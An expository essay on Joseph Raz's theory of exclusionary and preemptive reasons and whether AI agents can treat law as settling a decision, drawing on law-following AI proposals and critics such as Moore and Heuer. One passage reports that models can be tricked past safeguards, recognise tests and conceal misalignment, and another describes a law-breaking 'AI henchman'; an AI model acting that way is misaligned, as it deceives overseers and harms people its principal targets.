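# Raz's exclusionary reasons and whether an AI can treat the law as preemptive

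## What it means to follow a law for a reason

To philosophers of law, following a law means doing what it requires because of the law, though they disagree about what that "because" involves. On Joseph Raz's account, one of the best known, someone who accepts a law's authority lets it replace part of their own weighing of what to do. The question has become practical now that companies sell AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on a computer with little supervision. In *Law-Following AI* (2025), O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues argue that the law should require such agents to obey it, at least where the stakes are high. It is not obvious whether an AI agent can obey in Raz's sense or can only treat the law as a very strong reason to be weighed against others.

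Suppose a retailer puts an AI agent in charge of its customer database, and a manager tells the agent to delete every order record more than two years old. The manager has good reasons, since storage costs money and deleted records can't be stolen. But a statute requires the retailer to keep order records for six years. The agent leaves the records alone, so the retailer has complied. We can't tell from the database whether the agent followed the statute, because the records would also be there if the agent had never heard of the statute and had tried to delete them but failed.

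### Reasons, and reasons about reasons

A reason for action is a fact that counts for or against doing something. For example, the storage bill is a reason to delete the records, and the statute is a reason to keep them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016) distinguishes normative reasons, which favour an action, from motivating reasons, for which someone acts. The two can differ, since the statute favours keeping the records even if the agent has never heard of it, and an agent can keep them without regard to the statute. To follow the statute for a reason, the agent has to keep the records because of the same fact that favours keeping them.

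Raz (2007), in *Reason & Reasons*, described Reason as a general capacity to recognise and respond to reasons, one that can operate in reflection. He distinguished it from hunger and the instinct to avoid fire, which respond only to particular kinds of reasons. A virus scanner is more like the instinct, since it reacts to only one sort of fact. A language model is harder to place because it can discuss nearly any consideration, although discussing a consideration is different from acting on it.

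Most decisions involve conflicting reasons, and people usually compare their strengths and do whatever has the most support overall. Philosophers call this acting on the balance of reasons. Suppose, with more precision than real reasons allow, that the reasons for deleting in the database case have weights of 4 for the manager's instruction, 3 for the storage bill and 2 for the risk of theft, while the reasons for keeping have weights of 10 for the statute and 1 for the chance that a customer will want an old receipt. Keeping has more support, 11 to 9. If the weight of the storage bill rises from 3 to 6, deleting has more support, 12 to 11.

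Everything on that list is a first-order reason, a consideration that counts for or against doing something. A second-order reason is a reason to act, or not to act, for some other reason. Suppose the retailer has told its staff to leave storage costs to the finance department, and a clerk is deciding whether to delete old product photographs that no statute covers. Storage cost, at 3, favours deleting them and occasional usefulness, at 2, favours keeping them, so the balance of reasons favours deletion. A clerk who respects the policy keeps them, even though the clerk knows that storage costs as much as before. The policy removes storage cost from the clerk's decision but adds no reason to keep the photographs.

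A second-order reason can also be a reason to act for a particular reason. If the retailer has promised customers that it will handle their deletion requests out of regard for their privacy, its staff have a reason to act out of that regard. An employee who grants every request purely for the good publicity reaches the right result without keeping the promise. Raz called second-order reasons not to act for certain other reasons "exclusionary reasons", and he built his account of authority on them.

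### Four ways to stay within the law

The agent's conduct can match the statute by accident. For example, the agent might mistype the name of a table, so that the command fails and the records survive.

Suppose an administrator has removed an AI agent's permission to delete records. The agent then faces a constraint, meaning a technical block that makes an action unavailable. A norm forbids an action but leaves it available, so whoever falls under the norm can break it. O'Keefe and colleagues, following the law professor Lawrence Lessig, give the speed bump as the standard physical example of control through design, though a determined driver can still get over one fast. The speed-limit sign beside it expresses a norm. O'Keefe and colleagues also suggest a stricter constraint for AI, chips that would not run any agent without a certificate that it follows the law. But constraints work only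 against actions that someone foresaw. An agent without the delete command might still overwrite the records or let the storage contract lapse.

In the remaining two cases, the agent could delete the records but refrains because of the statute. The two cases differ in how the statute enters into the agent's reasoning.

The statute may simply outweigh the other reasons, as it did at 11 to 9, but agents can give it weight for different reasons. O'Keefe and colleagues describe an "AI henchman", an agent loyal to its principal (the person it works for) that breaks the law whenever doing so serves that person's interests. Even a henchman obeys many laws. A drug smuggler drives under the speed limit because a traffic stop would be far worse than losing a few minutes, and a henchman would keep the order records if the likely fine exceeded the storage bill. O'Keefe and colleagues compare this attitude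 to that of the "bad man" in an 1897 essay by the American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes Jr., who cares about the law only because of its material consequences. Another agent might give the statute weight regardless of any fine. This is an improvement, because the agent would keep the records even if it were sure that nobody would ever check, but it would still delete them if the reasons for deleting them became strong enough.

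Finally, the statute may settle the matter. Once the agent works out that the statute covers these records, neither the storage bill nor the manager's annoyance affects whether it deletes them. The agent may still have much to decide about what the statute covers, such as whether a cancelled order counts as an order record, and about what to do within it, such as how to break the news to the manager. But it does not reconsider whether deletion would be worth it this time.

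In ordinary cases, an agent that treats the statute as outweighing everything else behaves the same as one that treats it as settling the matter. Can an AI system treat a law as settling the matter, and how would anyone know?

### How developers train a language model

Today's AI agents run on language models, which are mathematical functions with a very large number of adjustable values. Developers first train a model to predict the next word, or fragment of a word, at each point in huge quantities of text. After each batch of predictions, an automatic procedure adjusts the values slightly to make the words that actually came next more probable. By the end, the model can plausibly continue almost any text. The training text includes fraudulent emails as well as statutes, court judgments and legal advice, and the model can produce any of these.

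The developers then shape which of these things the model tends to produce. They have it answer questions or carry out tasks, they score the results, and the procedure shifts the values again so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. According to Kolt, Caputo and colleagues (2026) in *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI*, the scores come from a mixture of human feedback and feedback from other AI models, which judge the outputs against written specifications, usually from the developer. Some systems can also look up such a specification and deliberate over it before they answer. Several of these documents mention the law. O'Keefe and colleagues point out that the 2023 "constitution" for Anthropic's model Claude favoured responses with the least connection to illegal activity, and that the February 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec required models to comply with applicable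 laws.

Any disposition the model has toward statutes is stored in the same parameters as everything else it has learned, not in a line of code that says "keep order records for six years." The model may receive the text of a particular law only while it is working, through the retailer's instructions or a web search. A scorer can grade only what they can see, so a person who checks whether the agent kept the records will give the same mark to an agent that weighed the statute and to one that treated it as final. Many models now write out their reasoning before they act, and a scorer could read that too, but O'Keefe and colleagues caution that it is unclear how accurately the written reasoning reflects what produced the answer.

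This training has had mixed results. Kolt and colleagues note that users can trick some models into bypassing their safeguards, that some models recognise when someone is testing them, and that some at times conceal their misalignment. A model that behaves lawfully in tests may therefore behave differently elsewhere.

### The proposal for law-following AI

O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan, Tay and Winter want AI agents to refuse illegal orders and to refuse illegal means of carrying out lawful ones. They call such an agent a law-following AI. It would find the relevant law, read it in ordinary language, and consult a lawyer in hard cases, whereas earlier writers had mostly imagined programmers translating a few legal rules into code. O'Keefe and colleagues care most about core criminal and constitutional law, along with basic tort law, which covers civil wrongs such as negligence. They do not ask the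 agent to obey every law, and they allow that it might sometimes take an action that could turn out to be illegal.

One reason to build obedience into an AI agent is that the law may be unable to punish its lawbreaking afterwards. O'Keefe and colleagues give the example of a prison warden who wants to punish a disrespectful prisoner. The warden forges a doctor's note, the pharmacy withholds the prisoner's medicine, and the prisoner's eyesight is permanently damaged. In the United States, the prisoner can sue a human warden for violating a constitutional right. If the warden were an AI agent, the suit would fail because the statute that allows it applies only to a "person". A suit against the staff would also fail because they relied on the forged note in good faith, and in a state with strong immunity the prisoner couldn't sue the state either. Lawfare's *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop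 on Law-Following AI* (2026) report that few of the scholars present disputed that liability will deter a government's AI agents less than its human officials. For such government posts, O'Keefe and colleagues propose testing AI agents before deployment and permitting only those that reach a minimum score.

Developers could instead train agents to follow moral principles they choose themselves. Lawfare summarises the case for preferring law: democratic legislatures enact it, it comes from a short list of recognised sources, it tends to be more precise than morality, and courts exist to resolve disputes about its meaning.

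The proposal is less definite about the attitude an agent should take to the law once it has found it. In one place O'Keefe and colleagues ask for "a strong motivation to obey the law", a phrase they take from earlier writers, but a stronger motivation could override it. Elsewhere they call the law a "side constraint" on the agent's loyalty. In philosophy, a side constraint is a limit on how one may pursue a goal, and it is not normally weighed against the goal. They also invoke the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart's "internal point of view", the attitude of someone who accepts a rule as a standard for guiding and judging conduct. They leave open whether an AI can truly have that attitude, and they largely leave open the related dispute over whether AI agents have intentions. It is enough for them that developers can build an agent that acts like someone who has the attitude. That may well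 be enough for a government choosing a prison administrator, provided the agent keeps acting that way under pressure, which may depend on which attitude it is imitating.

### Duties for something that is not a person

The proposal faces a legal difficulty because laws impose duties on persons, and AI agents are not legal persons. O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *AI Agents Must Follow the Law*, concede that because no law currently applies to an AI, telling one to follow the law is a bit like telling a cow or a rock to do so.

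The original article's solution is a new legal category, the "legal actor", which is an entity that has legal duties and whose actions the law attributes to it, whether or not it has any rights. The law already does the reverse for small children and comatose patients, who have rights but few or no duties. Slavery is an ugly precedent for imposing duties without rights, and O'Keefe and colleagues acknowledge it and reject it as a model. Their argument for the category starts from what an agent can do. We blame the stabber and not the knife, but if a knife could perceive that someone was about to commit murder with it and could retract its blade, it would be reasonable to require it to do so.

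Some workshop participants objected that talk of duties for AI would draw attention away from the developers. The Lawfare article replies that developers are creating and directing a new kind of actor, and should have a duty of their own to make it law-following. Other participants thought duties without any rights were unworkable because, to judge an agent fairly, a court might have to allow it a lawyer or an appeal. The article accepts this, but adds that agents could still have far fewer rights than most legal persons. In *The Law-Following AI Framework*, Hernandez Delgado (2025) looked for existing entities with legal duties but no full personhood, and found a possible analogue in Spanish law.

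A simpler solution would be to leave the law's categories alone and say that an AI agent "breaks the law" whenever it does something that would have been illegal for a human. O'Keefe (2025), in *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?*, calls this the fictive approach and contrasts it with the actual approach, on which the agent itself has the duty. The fictive approach fits the way people talk, and lawyers already reason this way when they ask what the consequences would be if a king who is immune from prosecution were not immune. Kolt and colleagues note that recent California and New York statutes use similar wording, referring to AI conduct that would amount to murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human committed it.

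O'Keefe prefers actual duties, mainly because the comparison with a human may not work. Agents may soon copy themselves, deal with hundreds of people at once and erase their own memories, and a jury would struggle to say whether a human who did the same had acted illegally. The comparison also fails for laws written only for AI, which no human could violate. Another reason is that an agent with no duties can't commit a tort, so the doctrine that makes employers liable for their employees' torts wouldn't apply.

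In the database case, the statute binds the retailer, and a human clerk who deleted the records would have broken the law only if the statute also applies to employees. If it covers only the firm, then on the fictive approach the agent that deletes six years of records has done nothing illegal, although it has put its employer in breach. A legislature that took the actual approach could create the missing duty directly by forbidding AI agents to destroy records that the firms using them must keep.

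Giving an AI agent actual legal duties and training it to behave as if it had them might lead to the same everyday conduct. But an agent with a duty would be obeying a statute addressed to it, while an agent without one conforms to a rule addressed to somebody else because its developer or employer wants it to. AI agents are in the second position under the law as O'Keefe describes it.

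## Raz's account of directives that replace the agent's own weighing

In 1970 the philosopher Robert Paul Wolff claimed that authority always conflicts with our duty to be morally autonomous, which roughly means making up our own minds about what is right. Gur (2024), in *The Razian Response to Philosophical Anarchism*, points out that Raz answered Wolff on Wolff's own terms. Without playing down the importance of autonomy, Raz argued that people can sometimes do better by letting someone else's decision replace their own, and that a rational person can see this and act accordingly.

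Raz (1939–2022) worked on the problem for most of his career. His *Practical Reason and Norms* (1975, reissued 1999) introduced exclusionary reasons, and *The Morality of Freedom* (1986) built a theory of authority around them. In the memoir *Joseph Raz*, Finnis counts both among Raz's influential early books. In a 2006 article, *The Problem of Authority*, Raz revised parts of the theory and defended the rest.

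### Ann and Jeremy

An early case in *Practical Reason and Norms* concerns Ann, who wants to invest her money. Late one evening a friend tells her about a complicated investment that she must accept by midnight. All the papers are on her desk, and she could work out whether the offer is good by studying them for a couple of hours. But she has had a long, upsetting day and doesn't trust her judgment, so she turns the offer down.

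Ann has not concluded that the investment is bad. If her friend points to the high expected return, she can agree that this is a reason to invest and still decline. A high fee would be an ordinary reason against investing, which a high enough return would outweigh. Her tiredness, by contrast, has no bearing on how good the investment is. It is a reason not to act tonight on her own view of the return, the fee or anything else in the papers.

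In the other case, a commanding officer orders a soldier, Jeremy, to take a tradesman's van. A friend urges him to disobey and gives weighty reasons. Jeremy admits that the friend may be right but thinks it makes no difference, because it is not a subordinate's place to decide what would be best. He would refuse an order to commit an atrocity, but this is an ordinary order, so he takes the van.

In the passage that Moore (2023) quotes in *Requiem for a Concept*, Jeremy has no doubts about his own judgment and is convinced that the balance of reasons clearly favours disobeying. Unlike Ann's tiredness, the officer's order also creates a new reason for action, in this case a reason for Jeremy to take the van.

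Many readers will find Jeremy's attitude worrying. Raz was describing how people reason when they accept someone's authority, and the description can be accurate even if Jeremy's officer has no right to the van or to Jeremy's obedience. Raz answered the question of whether anyone ever has such a right in a separate part of his theory.

### How the kinds of reason fit together

The scope of an exclusionary reason is the set of first-order reasons it rules out acting on. Jeremy's order excludes, among other things, the tradesman's inconvenience, which would otherwise be a good reason to leave the van where it is.

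Exclusionary reasons defeat other reasons by excluding them as grounds for action, not by outweighing them. Heuer (2023), in *The Point of Exclusionary Reasons*, gives the example of someone who has promised to meet a friend for lunch and then hears that a neighbour is giving a brunch. The food will be delicious, and it would be a good chance to get to know the neighbours. The brunch may even be the better way to spend the day, all things considered. The promise still settles the matter, because it excludes the brunch's attractions as reasons for breaking it, without making them any weaker.

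Raz held that when an exclusionary reason conflicts with a reason inside its scope, the exclusionary reason always prevails. Strength matters only between reasons of the same order, as when two second-order reasons conflict. In the database example, the statute had a weight of 10, and the balance favored deletion once the storage bill rose from 3 to 6. If the statute instead gives the agent an exclusionary reason with storage costs in its scope, the agent keeps the records whether the bill rises to 6 or to 60.

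The scope of the exclusion is limited. If an elderly relative urgently needs help at lunchtime, Heuer's promisor may well have to let the friend down, because a promise to have lunch does not exclude reasons of that kind. Those reasons are weighed against the promise in the ordinary way. Jeremy's remark about atrocities marks a limit on the scope of military orders. Scope can also depend on how much is at stake, so that an order excludes minor harms to civilians from consideration but not grave ones.

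It can be hard to say which reasons a directive excludes. The retention statute presumably excludes the cost of storage as a reason to delete records, but it is less clear whether it excludes the risk that a thief will use old records to find a customer who is hiding from a violent ex-husband. In *On the Exclusionary Scope of Razian Reasons*, Moreso (2024) admires Raz's theory but has doubts about how far legal norms exclude other reasons for judges and for citizens.

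Orders also give people first-order reasons. The officer could have told Jeremy to take a lorry, or to guard the van all night, and Jeremy would have had a reason to do that instead. Philosophers call such a reason content-independent, because its force comes from who gave the order and not from the merits of what the order requires. Requests and threats give people new reasons too. If a friend asks to borrow your van, the request is a reason to lend it, but you may still consider whether you need the van yourself. A robber who demands it at gunpoint gives you a very strong reason to hand it over, but you may still weigh the danger against the value of the van. As Moore explains, Raz thought that an order differs from both because it comes with an exclusionary reason.

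Raz used the term "protected reason" for a first-order reason to do something combined with an exclusionary reason against acting on some of the reasons that conflict with it. He analysed rules in the same way, and thought that legal norms at least purport to give protected reasons.

Heuer adds that a promise excludes certain reasons only as grounds for breaking it. The promise is a reason to turn up to the lunch, but it doesn't require any particular motive for going. A promisor who goes mainly because the friend is good company therefore does nothing wrong, even though "I'd enjoy myself more elsewhere" was an excluded reason for staying away. Similarly, an employee who keeps the order records partly out of a dislike of deleting things has not violated the statute.

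### The arbitrator

Promises and orders both give protected reasons, but Raz thought that an authority's directive should also be a judgment about whether the required action is a good idea. A promise to have lunch, by contrast, need not reflect any judgment about whether lunch is a good idea. Raz modeled such directives on the decisions of an arbitrator, someone two people agree to let settle their dispute.

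Suppose a builder bills a homeowner £9,000 for a new bathroom, and the homeowner refuses to pay because some of the tiles have cracked. The builder replies that the homeowner insisted on cheap tiles. They go to an arbitrator, who inspects the bathroom, listens to both of them and orders the homeowner to pay £6,000.

The cracked tiles and the homeowner's choice of materials already affected what the homeowner owed before the arbitrator arrived. Raz called such considerations dependent reasons, and he gave the same name to the ruling because it depends on them. According to the dependence thesis, an authority should base its directives, among other factors, on reasons that already apply to the people it directs. An arbitrator who tosses a coin or favours the builder in the hope of future work does not meet this requirement. The relevant reasons need not serve the subject's interests. The homeowner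 has a reason to pay for good work even though it costs them money, and an army may base its orders on soldiers' duties to people they will never meet.

The thesis concerns what authorities should do, so a ruling can rest on the right reasons and still be wrong. Even if £5,000 would have been fairer, one party has to pay £6,000 and the other has to accept it, or there would have been little point in going to an arbitrator.

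The arbitrator's ruling is now a reason for the homeowner to pay £6,000. In a passage that Himma quotes in *Just cause you're smarter than me doesn't give you a right*, Raz said that this reason sums up the others and takes their place, so it should not be weighed alongside them. The preemption thesis holds that someone subject to an authority should let its directive replace some of the other relevant reasons rather than add it to all of them. Raz called such directives preemptive. A preemptive reason is a kind of protected reason that excludes the considerations it was supposed to reflect.

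Raz argued that a directive replaces the reasons behind it because adding it to them would be double counting. Suppose the homeowner accepts the ruling as a serious consideration and then takes off another £2,000 because the tiles are cracked. The arbitrator has already reduced the bill for the cracks, so the homeowner is charging the builder for them twice. The builder could make the same error by demanding an extra £1,000 because the homeowner chose the tiles. Bustamante (2021), in *Can Raz's Pre-Emption Thesis Survive under a Dworkinian Theory of Law*, quotes Raz's conclusion that one may count the directive or the reasons that support it but not both. Counting only the reasons would also avoid the error, but it would return the two parties to their original disagreement about what the tiles are worth.

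Double counting can also favour the directive. The legislature may have considered customers who want an old receipt when it chose six years for order records. If so, an agent that gives the statute a weight of 10 and then adds 1 for receipts counts those customers twice in favour of keeping the records.

Like any other exclusionary reason, the arbitrator's ruling has a limited scope. It replaces only the reasons the arbitrator had to consider. The homeowner may disregard the ruling if the builder turns out to have bribed the arbitrator or if important new evidence unexpectedly appears, but not simply because the arbitrator gave too little weight to the cracks.

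### When an authority is legitimate

The builder and the homeowner agreed to arbitration, but most people never agreed to obey a government, so Raz needed another explanation of how a government could have authority over them. His answer was the normal justification thesis, which Bustamante quotes from *The Morality of Freedom*. On this thesis, the normal way to show that one person has authority over another is to show that the second person would probably comply better with the reasons that apply to them by accepting the first person's directives as binding than by trying to follow those reasons directly. Raz called the whole theory the service conception because, on this view, authorities exist to serve the people they direct.

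Raz used error rates to argue that accepting a directive as binding does better than giving it a lot of weight. Suppose a patient has to answer a hundred yes-or-no questions about which medicines are safe to take together. On her own she would get 30 wrong. The drug regulator gets 10 wrong, and they never err on the same question, so they disagree on 40 questions and the regulator is right about 30 of those. If the patient defers completely, she makes 10 mistakes.

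Now suppose she only leans towards the regulator, giving its view enough extra weight to change her mind in half of the disagreements. If her confidence is unrelated to who is right, the regulator will be right in about 15 of the 20 cases in which she gives way and about 15 of the 20 in which she holds out. She will then make about 5 mistakes in the first group and 15 in the second. Her total of about 20 is lower than the 30 she would have made alone, but twice the 10 she would have made by always deferring.

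The argument depends on its assumption about confidence. If the patient's firmest convictions are also her most reliable ones, she might do best to defer except when she is very sure, and giving the regulator's view a large but finite weight would have that effect.

Some authorities don't need to know better than their subjects. Before a law tells drivers which side of the road to use, neither side is correct, and drivers only need to all use the same one. A government that picks a side helps them avoid collisions, which they already had reason to do, even if its transport officials know no more than the drivers.

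The 2006 article added an independence condition to the normal justification thesis, under which an authority is legitimate only on matters where it is better to conform to reason than to decide for oneself without an authority's help. Choosing a spouse plausibly fails this condition. A government agency with excellent data might pick better spouses than people pick for themselves, but a marriage is valuable partly because the couple chose each other. Most people don't care in the same way about working out for themselves which medicines are safe.

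Gur argues that even if the service conception is correct, it does not resolve the tension that Wolff saw. On Gur's reading, one aspect of our autonomy gives way to another. The independence condition seems to support this, because it would be unnecessary if people never lost anything by letting others decide.

The Minnesota Law Review's summary of *The Problem of Authority* mentions another common criticism, that political authority requires a special bond between rulers and ruled, and that the service conception overlooks it. Raz considered whether consent could create this bond, or whether people's identification with their community might constitute it. His two conditions include neither, so a regulator can have authority over a patient who never consented to it and feels no loyalty to the state, if the conditions hold for her.

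On Raz's account, authority varies from one person to another and from one subject to another. A pharmacologist who knows more about a drug than the regulator's staff may have no reason to defer to them about it, although a patient does. The same pharmacologist may be bad at judging safe driving speeds and have good reason to follow the traffic laws. Bustamante quotes Raz's remark that for every person "the question has to be asked afresh".

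### Clear mistakes and great mistakes

Raz himself raised an objection to the requirement to ask afresh. If a directive binds me only when it serves my reasons well, I seem to have to examine the reasons it was supposed to replace to find out whether it binds me. Raz considered a version of the objection in which directives lose their force if they go too far wrong. Someone who has to check every directive for large errors will have to redo the whole calculation, so the authority saves them no work.

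Raz's reply was that a great mistake need not be a clear one. If exactly one of thirty numbers has a decimal fraction and somebody's total is a whole number, the total is clearly wrong, although it may be out by less than one. Another total might be out by several thousand, and nobody would know without adding up the column again. So a person could refuse to follow clearly wrong directives and still leave the weighing of reasons to the authority. A retention statute whose required period ended before it began would be clearly wrong. A statute that required six years where two would have been far better might be a much greater mistake, but only someone who went back over storage costs, privacy and customers' needs could show it. Raz took no position on whether clear mistakes make directives non-binding. He argued only that such a limit would not destroy the point of having an authority.

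Raz also distinguished mistakes about the merits from mistakes about jurisdiction, the limits of the authority's power. If two people ask an arbitrator to settle a building bill, the arbitrator has no power to decide who gets their dog. The two people can ignore a ruling about the dog without considering who would look after it better.

Margaret Martin, whose book *Judging Positivism* Bustamante discusses, thinks this reply fails because, on Raz's own theory, the limits of an authority's jurisdiction depend on whether following it serves the subject's reasons, and nobody can check this without weighing those reasons. Bustamante concedes a good deal to Martin but thinks one could still argue that certain bodies should have exclusive power over certain questions even though they will sometimes get the answers wrong. His example is the Brazilian Senate's removal of President Dilma Rousseff in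 2016. He says nearly all serious academic lawyers in Brazil thought she had committed no impeachable offence, but few argued that the error deprived the decision of its force.

The Brazilian example makes it plausible that people can treat a decision as binding while thinking it badly wrong, much as Jeremy does. It is weaker evidence that the decision was legitimate in Raz's sense, since people may go along with a senate for fear of something worse. Martin's objection is less damaging if people can judge an authority by its record. The patient can learn, perhaps from published reviews of past decisions, that the regulator is right more often than she is, without checking its reasoning about the tablet in her hand.

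### What the law claims

Raz thought that law by its nature claims legitimate authority. Strictly speaking, officials make this claim. As Moore puts Raz's point, they typically tell citizens to obey the law without judging the merits of each law for themselves. A robber who demands a wallet makes no claim to legitimate authority.

Governments claim to bind everyone in their territory on any matter they choose to regulate. Raz believed that this claim is very often false, at least in part. A piecemeal test is unlikely to justify one that broad. Gur describes Raz as a moderate anarchist because Raz doubted that there is any general obligation to obey the law, whereas Wolff thought the idea of justified authority was unsound.

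A statute can therefore be legally valid, meaning that the legislature made it in the way the legal system requires, and still lack legitimate authority over a particular person. It isn't preemptive for that person. They may have excellent reasons to comply, such as avoiding a fine or not upsetting the plans of people who rely on the rule, but they are free to weigh those reasons in the usual way. Even a just statute may lack authority over someone who would do as well without it. Raz's examples of soldiers, patients and drivers give little direct guidance on how these conditions apply to a machine.

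Raz also concluded that because the law claims authority, it must be capable of having it, even if the claim is false. Its directives must therefore be able to replace people's own reasons, which is possible only if people can find out what a directive requires without going back over those reasons. A clerk can apply the rule "Keep order records for six years" without any opinion about what is fair to customers. If the rule were "Keep order records for as long as is fair to everyone", the clerk would have to do the weighing that the rule should have made unnecessary. The American legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin, who rejected the theory, wrote in a passage quoted by Bustamante that it implies nothing can count as law "if citizens must use moral judgment to identify its content". A lot of legislation contains words like "reasonable" and "fair", and on Raz's view such provisions leave much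 of the decision to whoever applies them.

### Three things that "excluding a reason" might mean

So far, "excluding" a reason has meant not acting for it. Moore, who debated the idea with Raz in the 1980s, distinguishes this meaning from two others. A case that Heuer takes from Raz shows how the three differ. A parent promises to choose a child's school based only on the child's interests, and so to ignore the fees and the length of the journey.

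In what Moore calls the motivational sense, the promise is a reason for the parent not to let the fees influence the choice. In the justificatory sense, the promise makes the fees irrelevant to which school it would be right to choose. In the heuristic sense, the promise is a reason for the parent not to think about the fees, or at least not to deliberate about them.

Raz meant the motivational sense, and Moore reports that he kept to it for nearly fifty years. In this sense, an exclusionary reason does not by itself change which action has the most support, a consequence Heuer admits is surprising. The parent therefore ought to conform to the balance of all the first-order reasons, including the fees, but ought not to be guided by the excluded ones.

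These two demands can require different choices. Suppose the best school for the child is expensive and far away, and the added cost makes the cheap school round the corner the better choice overall. The parent should choose the expensive school, but the fees are still a real burden, and it makes sense to regret them. Heuer takes this conflict as a sign that the promise has not cancelled the reasons it excludes. If the cheap school had also been best for the child, the parent would have been lucky. Neither the regret nor the luck would make sense if the fees had stopped mattering.

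Raz also imagined that the parent thinks only about the child's interests but misreads an inspection report and picks the cheap school by mistake. The parent has avoided the excluded reasons and has also, by accident, done what all the reasons together support. A parent who reasoned correctly could not have done both. With some hesitation, Raz called the parent lucky and added that perhaps we should call the child unlucky. He thought the luck was straightforward when the exclusion exists merely to save labour, time or anxiety. If a shopper who always buys the same washing powder to avoid comparing prices picks up a cheaper and equally good one by mistake, nobody has grounds for complaint.

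Raz rejected the heuristic sense because he saw nothing wrong with thinking about excluded reasons. Ann could read through the investment papers for amusement or as an exercise, so long as she didn't trust her conclusions enough to act on them. The losing party to an arbitration may go over the case for years and tell everyone that the arbitrator misjudged it. The ruling excludes only acting on those thoughts by withholding the money. Likewise, if an AI agent writes three paragraphs about storage costs and then keeps the records, it has failed to exclude those costs in Raz's sense only if they influenced its decision about the records.

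Many readers still thought the benefit of excluding reasons was having less to think about. In the postscript he added to *Practical Reason and Norms* in 1990, Raz agreed that the benefit often concerns thinking, but held that deliberation is burdensome because people deliberate in order to let certain reasons guide what they do. If those reasons are not going to guide them, thinking about them is no burden. Moore answers that a tired person has reason to avoid reopening the question while the answer could still change, rather than to avoid idle reflection, and this looks like a reason about thinking after all. Moore seems right about Ann, who would do well to stop deliberating and go to bed. The heuristic sense fits Jeremy less well, since he can listen to his friend's arguments all evening and still take the van.

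Raz has more trouble with preemption. The worry about double counting concerns a sum of reasons for and against an action, and Moore argues that this sum determines whether the action is right. If the cracked tiles must be left out of this sum once the arbitrator has ruled, then the ruling has changed what bears on the right thing to do, which is exclusion in the justificatory sense. Moore also concludes that neither laws nor promises give exclusionary reasons in any sense, though many people believe they do.

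Raz may have come to share part of the worry. He had claimed since 1975 that exclusionary reasons are the best explanation of preemption, but in a footnote to an unpublished paper of November 2021, which Moore quotes, he said he would "remain non-committal" about this. Moore guesses that Raz had seen that the motivational sense could not explain preemption. Raz's wording is more guarded, and he does not withdraw the preemption thesis. A person could accept that the arbitrator's £6,000 replaces everyone's earlier arguments about the tiles and still doubt that a reason not to act for other reasons explains the replacement.

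## The view that a directive is only one weighty reason

Exclusionary reasons have had critics since the 1970s. In *Are there exclusionary reasons?*, Faggion reports widespread doubt about whether any exist and even whether the idea makes sense.

The critics' main alternative is that a directive is a first-order reason, often a very strong one, which people weigh with everything else. On this view, Jeremy takes the van because disobeying an officer is worse than inconveniencing a tradesman, even though he tells his friend that it isn't his place to decide. If everyone who obeys does so in this way, then an AI agent that merely gives a statute heavy weight obeys it just as people do.

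### Water behind a dam

Moore thinks that a valid reason always counts according to its weight, and that the many people who believe some moral rules exclude consequences altogether are mistaken. In his view, the rule against stealing seems to exclude the benefits of theft only because stealing is bad enough to outweigh them in nearly every case. Large enough benefits would justify a theft. Each rule has its own threshold, so it takes less to justify a theft than a killing.

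A small benefit of breaking a rule counts even when it makes no visible difference. Raz suggested an image for this when he and Moore taught an ethics seminar together in 1989. Someone standing below a dam sees no water until it comes over the top, but the water at the bottom is holding up the water that spills. Moore applies the same reasoning to laws, orders and promises.

The image raises a problem for the view that a rule excludes minor harms but not catastrophes. A catastrophe often consists of many smaller harms, and it is hard to see how each could count for nothing until there are enough of them.

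Raz could accept all of this, because on his account excluded reasons keep their force. Heuer calls the opposite view magic. Raz denied, in the 1990 postscript and elsewhere, that a reason to do something is automatically a reason to do it *for that reason*. Suppose your friends are waiting at home to throw you a surprise party. You have a reason to go home, but if you went for that reason there would be no surprise. In general you satisfy a reason by doing what it favours, whatever prompts you to do it. So a patient who weighs her reasons badly may satisfy them better by deferring to the drug regulator than by trying to act on them, and she can defer while agreeing that they all count.

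Moore also objects that legislators and commanders want people to do as they are told and don't care about their motives. He allows rare exceptions, where the law forbids acting for a particular reason. A landlord may be free to evict a tenant for no reason at all but not in revenge for a complaint. A legislature may give veterans a hiring preference that happens to disadvantage women, but may not adopt it in order to disadvantage them.

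Heuer's version of exclusion applies only to reasons for *breaking* a promise or a rule, so it fits the legislators' indifference well enough. But it has a gap, which Heuer shows with two cases. In the first, David has promised to have dinner with a friend. He is so exhausted that staying at home would be best overall, but the promise excludes his tiredness. He stays at home anyway because an unreliable neighbour told him heavy snow was coming. Dangerous snow would be a good excuse, and the promise doesn't exclude it, but there is no snow. In the second, Sophie, a doctor, forgets a test that she is obliged to carry out before surgery.

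Both have clearly failed in their obligations, but neither acted for an excluded reason. David acted on a false belief, and forgetting isn't acting for a reason. David also did what all the reasons together supported. If the promise forbids him only from staying at home *because he is tired*, it is unclear what he did wrong.

Heuer solves this by adding a requirement to act on the balance of the reasons that remain after exclusion. In David's case, those reasons favoured dinner. Heuer derives the requirement from the ban on acting for excluded reasons. Someone who asks "Should I keep my promise?" and reasons correctly has to base the answer on reasons, and since the excluded ones are not allowed, it must be based on the others. Raz had said much the same in his 1989 reply to Moore, where he wrote that the right action from the agent's perspective is the one that the unexcluded reasons indicate.

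Heuer sees the danger that, if the remaining reasons settle what David should do, the ban on acting for the excluded ones may look redundant, and the theory would no longer need second-order reasons. The answer is that the ban comes first and explains the requirement. This is fair, but it moves Raz closer to those who think exclusion affects what one ought to do and not only what should motivate one to do it.

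Adams, in *In defense of exclusionary reasons*, thinks that Raz's mistake was to bring in motives, and that an exclusionary reason disqualifies another reason from counting towards a particular kind of choice. In American courts, for example, a jury has to ignore a confession that the police obtained illegally, even if it is reliable. But a faked confession is not evidence at all, so there is nothing to exclude.

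Moore had objected that nobody has that sort of power over morality. Adams tests the objection on a driver who sees an injured animal beside a highway where it is illegal to stop. The objection would be that no traffic law can make the animal's suffering irrelevant. Adams replies that the law disqualifies the suffering only as a reason for stopping there. It is still a reason to phone animal control, come back by a safe route, or campaign to change the law.

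Adams's case of a teacher marking essays is more persuasive. If a teacher's fondness for a student were merely outweighed by the duty to mark fairly, then a very great fondness might justify a slightly higher mark, but it doesn't justify even half a point. The highway case is harder, because almost anyone would say that the driver should stop if a badly injured child were lying there.

### Turning a weight down to zero

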